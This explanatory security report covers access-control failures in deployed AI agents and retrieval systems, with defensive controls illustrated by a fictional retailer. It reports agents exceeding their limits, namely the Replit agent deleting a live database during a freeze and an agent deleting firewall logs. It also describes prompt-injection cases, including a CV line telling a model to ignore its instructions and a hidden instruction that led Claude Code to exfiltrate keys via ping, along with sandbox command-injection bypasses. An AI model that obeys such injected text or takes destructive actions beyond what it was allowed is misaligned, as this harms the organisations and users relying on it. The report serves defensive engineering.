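# Ordinary security failures in deployed AI systems: excess agent credentials, retrieval that ignores permissions, open vector stores and missing logs

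## What makes a security failure in an AI system ordinary?

Organisations that use a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, usually run it inside a larger software system. The surrounding software signs users in, searches documents, calls other programs and keeps records. Many of its failures are of kinds that security engineers understood long before language models existed. This report covers four of them. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools that act on other systems, can have more access than its work requires. A document search can return passages that the user has no right to read. A database of indexed company text can answer anonymous requests from the internet. The system can also act without leaving a usable record of what it did.

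None of these failures requires a new attack on a model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, treats agents as hybrids of language models and traditional software that inherit the security concerns of traditional software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies in allied countries, likewise places AI security within ordinary cyber security.

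### The parts of a deployed system

Merrow, a fictional retailer of kitchen appliances, runs two AI systems. Its staff assistant answers employees' questions by searching company documents. Its support agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

Suppose Dana, a user who works in purchasing, asks the staff assistant how much notice Merrow must give its kettle supplier. Her question goes first to the application, conventional code that signs her in, adds the developers' standing instructions and passes text between the other parts. Merrow's contracts were not in the model's training data, so the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. In some designs the application sends the model the question and the model requests the search, while in simpler ones the application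 searches first and sends the question and passages together.

The search needs an index, which Merrow's engineers built beforehand. They split every document into chunks, passages short enough to index and retrieve on their own, and used a second model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A database called a vector store holds the embeddings and usually the original text. When Dana asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too, and the vector store returns the chunks whose embeddings are nearest.

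That calculation doesn't take account of who Dana is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces a similar request through an insurer's claims assistant and stresses the same gap: the results should depend on what the claims officer is allowed to see, but the vector store has no information about that unless someone supplies it. In its example, by the end of the day the answer is stored in the session, the conversation history, a cache that serves other staff and the system's trace, and it may be on its way into training data.

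The support agent adds tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund" that the application offers to the model along with descriptions. The model only produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, and conventional code reads that text and makes the call. Merrow connects its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call external tools. Each tool calls a downstream system, such as the order database, the payment provider or the mail server. The downstream system accepts the call because the tool presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets software act on another system. The credential's scope is the set of operations and data that it permits. Often the credential belongs to a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, and several programs may share that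 account for years.

The last failure is missing logs. Logs are part of a system's telemetry, the records it produces while running, which engineers use to monitor and reconstruct its actions. Darapaneni and colleagues want those records to show, for any request, why the system acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed.

### Authentication and authorisation

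Two checks, authentication and authorisation, govern access to all these parts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions, and so the entity that an investigator can hold to account. For a document, authorisation relies on an access control list (ACL), which records which users and groups may read or change it.

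A system can identify who is making a request and still fail to check what they are allowed to do. Merrow's staff assistant may sign Dana in correctly and then search the index through a service account that can read every document in the company. The payment provider authenticates Merrow's refund service but cannot tell which customer's ticket prompted the refund. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared systems is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

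Oversharing means that a file's source permissions are broader than its owner intended, so the access check works correctly but lets too many people open the file. When several customers or business units share infrastructure, each is called a tenant, and its data must stay separate from the others'. Merrow is one tenant of the company that hosts its vector store.

At Merrow the four failures would look like this:

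- The support agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but its credential also permits it to export the whole customer table.
- Dana asks the staff assistant about pay bands and receives a chunk of a colleague's salary review, which she could not open in the document system.
- A developer gave the assistant's vector store a public internet address and never turned on authentication, so anyone who finds the address can read the chunks.
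- A run of suspicious refunds comes to light, and Merrow's logs hold the agent's replies to customers but not the tool calls behind the payments.

### The principles these failures breach

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because, they said, no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Three of the principles apply directly to Merrow.

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Agents commonly break this rule. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), they operate by default as a single principal with full access to every tool and all data.

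The principle of fail-safe defaults is that nobody has access until someone grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in granting access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, and someone fixes it. When a system instead allows access unless someone is excluded, an error tends to let the wrong person in, which normal use doesn't reveal. Merrow's open vector store is an example of this second kind of error, since the staff assistant works equally well whether the store is open to the world or closed.

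Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Merrow's document system does this, but the index holds a second copy of the text, and a search of that copy bypasses the check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that triages tickets and relies on cached authorisation decisions. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component uses those stale decisions to reach account-management functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

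Saltzer and Schroeder discussed logging as "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes stand in for preventing it, but they listed it apart from their eight principles as one that fits computers only imperfectly. A clever intruder can erase the traces of a computer break-in, unlike the damage a burglar does to a filing cabinet. The agencies' guidance gives a modern example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to them.

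The other old idea is the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing data.

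Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to write there. If it carried a list of sensitive files, someone would have to revise the program whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. He argued that the underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that authority to write there.

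Like Hardy's compiler, Merrow's support agent uses its own authority to act on other people's input. It has Merrow's authority over payments and acts on text that customers write. If a ticket leads it to refund someone else's order, the payment provider accepts the agent's valid credential and issues the refund. Hardy's remedy here would be to give the agent a separate token for each ticket that covers only that customer's orders.

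*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) argues for applying the 1975 principles directly to agents. Case histories give this some support. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) examined eleven attacks on real AI products and named the older principles each one violated. They cite least privilege in six of the attacks and a failure to control where information flows in all eleven. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys from a developer's machine and send them out in the address lookup that the "ping" command performs. The product required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown domains, but it exempted ping by mistake.

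### A four-part test

That attack combines a familiar fault with an unfamiliar one. A control is a safeguard, technical or organisational, that people can specify, apply and check, and some controls would have stopped the ping command whatever the model did. To separate the two kinds of fault, call a failure ordinary and already controllable when it meets four conditions:

1. Security engineers knew this class of failure before AI systems had it.
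2. A control for it exists.
3. An organisation can apply that control now, with available products and skills.
4. The control works without relying on the model's judgement.

Merrow's four failures are ordinary, with some qualification. Excess privilege and unchecked access were standard topics in computer security by 1975. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, developers had forty years to add access controls to relational databases, while early releases of several vector databases shipped with no authentication. The controls are also familiar: narrower scope for credentials, a permission check on each retrieved chunk, a login on the vector store, and a log that conventional code writes and the agent cannot alter. The agencies' guidance lists several such measures to have in place before deploying any agent, including replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job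 is done.

The third condition needs the most care. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent that a developer asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. Perfect least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. But nobody can write that policy before the request arrives, and the next request may need a different one. Christodorescu and colleagues regard the general problem as open. Organisations can still set coarser limits today, and these are very useful. Merrow knows that no ticket requires an export of the customer table, so it can permanently remove that permission from the support agent. Noyan (2026) observes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however sophisticated its reasoning.

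The fourth condition decides most cases. Merrow could write in the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than £200, or it could set a £200 limit in the payment service. The two look alike in a policy document, but the instruction works only when the model follows it. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a check that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can search for the other 1%. The limit in the payment service applies every time, even if the model has been misled.

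### Why prompt injection fails the test

Prompt injection is text in an input or document that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

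In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as the latest member of an old family of failures in which a system confuses data with commands. The best-known example is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so the database can never read the input as a command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a similar solution for prompt injection. A database engine treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever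 fully remove the weakness.

So prompt injection arguably meets the first condition, but it fails the second, because no filter or training method stops it reliably. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Attackers who adapted to each defence got through most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some attacks do seem to meet real resistance, but not enough to rely on against someone who can send a hundred tickets.

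Newer defences work better but still fail the fourth condition, because a trained model, or a filter that is itself a model, still has to recognise the attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter built to detect injections blocked every attack in a fixed set, but let 28% through once the researchers rewrote the attacks to get past it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained models against a wide variety of simulated attacks, which reduced the average success rate of adaptive attacks to 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another.

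Suppose a customer's ticket to Merrow contains a hidden instruction to export the customer table. Merrow can reduce the chance that the model follows the instruction but cannot eliminate it. It can, however, change the agent's credential settings this afternoon so that the export is not permitted. This would not stop the injection, which could still lead the agent to issue a refund that its credential allows.

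## How do agents come to hold more access than they need?

A developer at Merrow picked a credential that worked for the support agent, and no later step in the project required anyone to review it. The credential also let the agent export the customer table, which nobody had decided it should be able to do. As with the open vector store, the mistake didn't show up in normal use.

### Routes to excess access

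The support agent began as a two-week prototype. Its developer used her own administrator key because she didn't yet know which tables the agent needed to read and was tired of permission errors. Merrow liked the prototype and put it into service with her key still in place.

A vendor's default settings can also give agents more access than they need. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs customers' agents on a platform called Bedrock AgentCore. A single command in the platform's starter toolkit sets up a new agent and creates its execution role, the identity whose permissions the agent's code uses. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that this role also covered the resources of other agents across the customer's account. An attacker who took over one agent could download the software images of all the others. An image could contain the identifier of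 that agent's memory, where it keeps past conversations, and the attacker could use the identifier to read the memory or plant false entries in it. The role also let the agent start any other agent in the account, including ones with higher privileges.

AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation, but left the default in place. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), published in October 2026 by another security firm, Zenity Labs, describes an attack that began with one chat message to one publicly reachable AgentCore agent. The message yielded the agent's AWS credentials, which gave access to the source code, private conversations and stored keys of every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. AWS doesn't regard this as a vulnerability, but according to Zenity it narrowed the default role between June and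 the end of September 2026. Both findings are researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on customers.

Agents also gain excess access through shared service accounts. When Merrow built its second AI system, the engineers reused the service account from the first, so the account now holds every permission that either system needs. The staff assistant doesn't handle payments, but its account can issue refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly. A thief who gets Merrow's key from the less guarded system gets the permissions of both, and Merrow can't cancel the key without stopping both systems.

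A token may also cover every customer when the task concerns only one. The support agent's token for the order database gives access to all orders, and the model fills in the customer number. Nothing outside the model checks that the number belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of the same fault: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Narrower tokens are possible with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a user permit a program to act on their account with another service without sharing a password. But Merrow would have to build a sign-in and consent step, whereas one token for everybody takes a minute to create.

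Agents also gain access as they gain tools. Merrow's support agent started with order lookup and refunds, then gained email, discount codes and a web browser. It holds the permissions for all of these tools all the time, although a typical ticket needs only a small part of the permissions for one or two. Reviewing each tool separately misses the risks of combining them. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable, but together they let the agent send customer records to a stranger. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes attacks that chain individually harmless tools in this way.

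Finally, some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and reuse the result. Suppose Merrow lets the support agent refund up to £1,000 during the January returns rush and lowers the limit to £200 in February. If the agent loaded its permissions in January and has run ever since, it can still refund up to £1,000. Checking permissions at each call, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires, prevents this. The same problem develops more slowly when an organisation reviews an agent's access only at deployment.

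### How other people use the agent's access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combine several of these routes in a hypothetical case. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the audit records look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action under its own identity.

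An attacker who controls a minor tool can gain control of the agent in at least two ways. If the tool's code runs in the same process as the agent, it may be able to read the agent's keys directly. If it runs elsewhere, it can still put a prompt injection in the text it returns to the model.

A low-privileged user can also misuse an agent's access without a compromised tool. Suppose Merrow lets its staff message the support agent about open tickets. A trainee whose own login can't approve refunds could ask the agent for one, and the payment provider would check the agent's permission, find it sufficient and pay. The trainee is in the same position as the user who named the billing file in Hardy's compiler example. Whether a trainee or a compromised tool misdirects the agent, the agent's permissions limit the damage, and the trainee's or tool's own permissions hardly matter.

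### How common is excess access?

Three studies have measured parts of the problem in publicly reachable agent software. None covered the agents that companies run internally, which presumably hold most of the valuable credentials.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to counting excess privilege directly. It examined skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and optional code that teach an agent to do a particular job. It classed an action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task still succeeded without it. One real skill, "deep-work", records a user's working sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and command history for transmission.

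To find such cases automatically, Wu and colleagues mapped each skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions and used a language model to mark as suspect any action that did not fit the skill's declared purpose. Their system then generated user requests that would reach the suspect actions and ran the skill with and without each one. They used a model to judge whether the user's task still succeeded and whether the request had authorised the action. Of 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, 8,328 contained a suspect action and 6,590 (9.6%) had confirmed excess. Plain-language instructions were the main source, affecting 5,541 skills, while code affected 1,498 (449 had both).

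The figure is a fairly good estimate for those marketplaces. A manual audit of 300 positive results found that about 94% of them were correct, and the system caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a separate set of 200 that people had labelled. False alarms inflate the count by about as much as misses reduce it. However, the figure excludes access that a skill holds but doesn't use. A skill that reads one folder but could read the whole disk isn't counted, so the share of skills with more access than they need may be much higher than a tenth.

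Wu and colleagues also show why excess is hard to define with a fixed rule. They describe a code-analysis skill that can send its report to an outside address. Sending the report is part of the job if the user asked to share it, but excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own machine.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, looked at capability instead. They scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through MCP, for calls to sensitive functions:

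| Type of function | Servers that call it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| File, such as reading or writing | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as allocating it directly | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues' scan records which functions an MCP application's code calls, not whether the tool needs them, so it can't establish their conclusion that these applications frequently operate with excessive privileges. A web-search tool, for example, has to use the network. Stronger evidence is that an MCP server on a desktop computer typically starts with broad privileges and no check like the one on a phone, where an app needs the user's permission to use the camera. Someone who installs a tool to publish blog posts may also be giving it the ability to start programs and copy files, as in one server that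 Li and colleagues examined by hand.

In the third study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether servers require a login before offering their tools. They found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one the opening message of the protocol, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

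A server that requires no login gives its privileges to every caller, though this is a different problem from excess privilege. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40% figure overstates the harm. In one exception, a company had connected an MCP server to its customer-management system for internal use and mistakenly left out authentication. Anyone who could reach the server could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

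Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. The most frequent flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with the login system automatically. Some servers let an anonymous program register any return address. An attacker can register their own address and lure a user into approving the connection, and the login system then sends the attacker the code that unlocks the user's account. The 119 are a small and unusual subset, because the researchers could test only servers that supported automatic registration and allowed them to complete a login. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls, and those servers may well be better protected.

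### Accidents, a theft and a demonstration

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software development. He reported on X that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted the data, called this unacceptable and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and production databases. The agent had write access to production data, which it didn't need for development work. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model and didn't change what the agent's credential allowed.

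In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a similar accident, in which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, deleted and recreated a working environment in December 2025 and interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had been using a misconfigured role that allowed more than it should have, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also said that the interruption affected only one service, a tool customers use to examine their costs, in one region in mainland China. Amazon may be right about the cause, but its account still describes excess access, because the role let someone destroy a production environment without a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

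Salesloft Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where those companies keep their sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that intruders had stolen the tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data. Google later said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The intruders searched the exported records, which included support cases, for passwords and cloud keys. The thefts did not depend on any model making a mistake. A sales chat tool has to look up contacts and record new leads. It is hard to see why most customers' tokens also had to permit the bulk export of support cases, though the necessary scope depended on how each customer used the product.

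BeyondTrust, a security company, demonstrated a flaw in September 2026, again on AWS's AgentCore platform. AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, which runs an agent's programs in a sealed-off environment, or sandbox. A helper function lets the agent install software packages there by inserting each package's name into a typed command. The function rejected names containing any of five dangerous characters but allowed line breaks, so when a name was followed by a line break and a second command, the second command ran too (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took*). AWS replaced this check with a stricter rule in April, but the BeyondTrust researcher, Sergio Garcia, got past that too by hiding a command inside square brackets, which package names may contain. The July version treats the whole name as plain text. AWS (2026) advises customers who can't upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated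 input away from the function.

Without escaping the sandbox, Garcia obtained the temporary credentials of the execution role that the customer had attached to the Code Interpreter. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), the exposure required a vulnerable version of the software, input that an attacker could influence, and a Code Interpreter with such a role. The damage depended on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach a role when the code doesn't need access to AWS, so any role would be unnecessary for an agent that only does sums on a spreadsheet.

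## How can an agent's access be cut down to its task?

Merrow's support agent needs access to other systems to do its job. When Tom, a customer, writes that his £45 kettle arrived broken, the agent has to look up his order and refund it. It currently uses an administrator key that its developer left in place, which permits both actions and nearly everything else. Merrow can narrow this access at several points between Tom's ticket and the payment.

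### One refund, control by control

Merrow first gives the support agent its own identity, separate from the developer's and the staff assistant's. This alone doesn't reduce what the agent may do, but it lets Merrow set the agent's permissions and cancel its access without stopping anything else. Merrow can do this with existing technology. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, describes how current standards for OAuth and for identifying software can serve agents too.

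Next, the agent needs a token that connects it to Tom. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define a standard way for a program to trade one token for another. Tom signed in to Merrow's website to write his ticket, so the application already holds a token for him. It sends Tom's token and the agent's own to Merrow's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and asks for a new token with a smaller scope. The new token can either make the agent look like Tom (impersonation) or identify both of them (delegation). Delegation suits Merrow better because the logs will then show that the agent acted and for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, records the person who authorised the access in the "sub" field, the agent using it in "act.sub", and the registered application in "client_id".

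Tom's own rights let him read his orders, but only Merrow can authorise refunds, so the authorisation server adds refunds to the token as a separate permission. The token combines authority from two sources, as Hardy's compiler did, and it is safe only if Merrow's order and refund services limit its use to Tom's orders.

Merrow also sets the token to expire after ten minutes. This limits how long a thief could use a stolen token, and how long the agent keeps access it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (2026) points out that access an agent needs for one step often stays available after that step ends. In its example, a coding agent changing a timeout setting needs a second file for part of the job and should lose access to it when that part is finished. A ten-minute expiry is less precise, since Tom's refund may take one minute and leave the token valid for another nine. Merrow could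 cancel the token as soon as the ticket closes, but its services would then have to check whether each token is still valid when it is used.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the credential identifies | The developer | Tom, with the support agent acting for him |
| What it permits | Anything an administrator can do | Reading and refunding orders |
| Whose records it covers | Every customer's | Tom's |
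| How long it works | Until someone cancels it | Ten minutes |
| What a thief could do | Export the customer table and refund any order | Read Tom's orders and refund them to Tom |

Merrow can make the new token even harder to misuse by binding it to one service and one sender, as *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes. The sender has to prove its identity when it presents the token, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, although one who took over the agent could. The profile is a draft, and *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an earlier proposal for an agent-specific extension, expired in February 2026. Merrow can exchange tokens today, but vendors' products may record the agent's identity differently.

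Even the new token is broader than the task, because an OAuth scope usually permits a type of operation rather than one specific action. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a token that permits transfers in general when the user's task calls for one transfer of $100 to Bob. Tom's token would similarly allow a refund on every order he has placed.

Merrow therefore checks every tool call before it runs. Conventional code compares the call with written rules and refuses anything that no rule allows, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The refund rule might require that the order matches the one in the ticket, the amount is no more than Tom paid, and nobody has already refunded the order. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute,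 a training organisation, call this check the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. They suggest two existing rule engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Developers generally have to add the check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't authorise individual calls by default.

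The same thinking applies to what a tool returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends limiting how much output reaches the model and redacting sensitive fields. The order lookup could leave out Tom's home address, which the agent doesn't need for a refund.

Tom's £45 refund goes through automatically, but refunds over £200 need a member of staff's approval because Merrow can't easily get the money back. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend human approval for every high-impact action, however confident the system is, and let low-impact ones run unattended.

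Finally, Merrow keeps backups of its order database in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *coding agent sandboxing does not solve authority isolation*, a coding agent found one over-privileged token and deleted a company's production data and its backups in nine seconds.

### Predicting a task's permissions

Merrow's engineers can write these rules in advance because one refund is much like another. A general assistant receives tasks that nobody has listed. In September 2026 Noyan tested a way to choose permissions for each task automatically, using a design from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. It has three layers:

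- A role ceiling lists the permissions that each department may ever use.
- A classifier, here a small language model, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- Prohibition rules break up dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, in departments that have no reason to do both.

The test used 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one, two or three points according to its risk, so an agent that held all 15 scored 31. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of that score on average, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%.

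That figure counts a permission as removed even when the task needed it. The ceiling and classifier together withheld at least one necessary permission on 23% of tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had required for deployment that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a permission they needed and that at least 90% of grants be correct, averaged across permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission less often than the small classifier alone (11% of tasks, compared with 21%) but granted an unnecessary one more often (42%, compared with 23%).

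An average of 4.85 of the original 31 points remained, and only about half a point of that came from unnecessary permissions, so a stricter classifier would mostly remove access that tasks require.

The prohibition rules removed nothing further when the classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that they block it only when it tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

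All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't measure resistance to attack. Noyan acknowledges that someone who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too much access. At Merrow the description would be a customer's ticket, which is what an attacker would write. The role ceiling and the checks on each call don't have this weakness, so Merrow should rely mainly on them.

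### Making privilege a cost in the agent's plan

These controls limit an agent but don't show it which of its options uses the least access. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed showing agents a penalty for using access, so that the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, could compare routes to the same goal.

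Under this proposal, an agent permanently holds only a small set of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within limits that its owner sets. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills steadily, and the agent can return a permission early to use less of the budget. When the budget runs out, the program that issues credentials takes back everything the agent has borrowed.

The price per minute is:

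cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

The weight w reflects the power of the requested access, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s reflects how close the agent is to combining three dangerous properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three that the agent's session already has. One property gives 1.5 and two give 3. A third would make s infinite, so the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget.

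Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted content, and now has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public code adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. In Parkinson and colleagues' illustration, an agent that reads first, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns both permissions uses 93 units. It would use 240 if it took both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes.

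In another simulation, a prompt injection tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The issuer refuses permission to publish because it would complete the dangerous combination. Rising prices limit the agent to eight private repositories (code collections), with access to each lasting 11 to 18 minutes.

The issuer enforces these limits even if the model ignores every price, but only when all the agent's access goes through the issuer. Access through a tool that keeps its own token would not be counted. The budget also limits the duration of access more than the harm. Eleven minutes is enough time to read a repository, so Parkinson and colleagues advise an outright ban or individual approval where misuse can't be undone. Their examples are simulations with parameters chosen for illustration.

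### Do agents choose the lower privilege?

The proposal left open whether showing agents the prices would change their behavior. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version the same month, with labels but no budget or enforcement. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent could complete its task with any of six tools, three ordinary and three far more powerful. For example, it could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed.

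The labels gave each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Without labels, the model Qwen3.5-397B turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of scenarios. Labels halved that rate to 19.1%, but mostly by delaying the switch. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, so the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to prefer least privilege and retry at the same level first, that share reached 51.1%, the largest gain among the eight models. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone worked better than combining it with labels.

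Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose tools with more privilege than the task needed, but with no labels or instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An agent can therefore have a low rate of excess privilege because it gives up early.

Models have more trouble when they must write the permissions themselves. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked which files each task would need to read, write or execute. Leading models often omitted necessary permissions and granted unnecessary or sensitive ones in the same answer, so making them generally stricter or looser wouldn't fix this. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. The researchers also tested a two-step method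 in which the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then examined each entry for a reason to remove it. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

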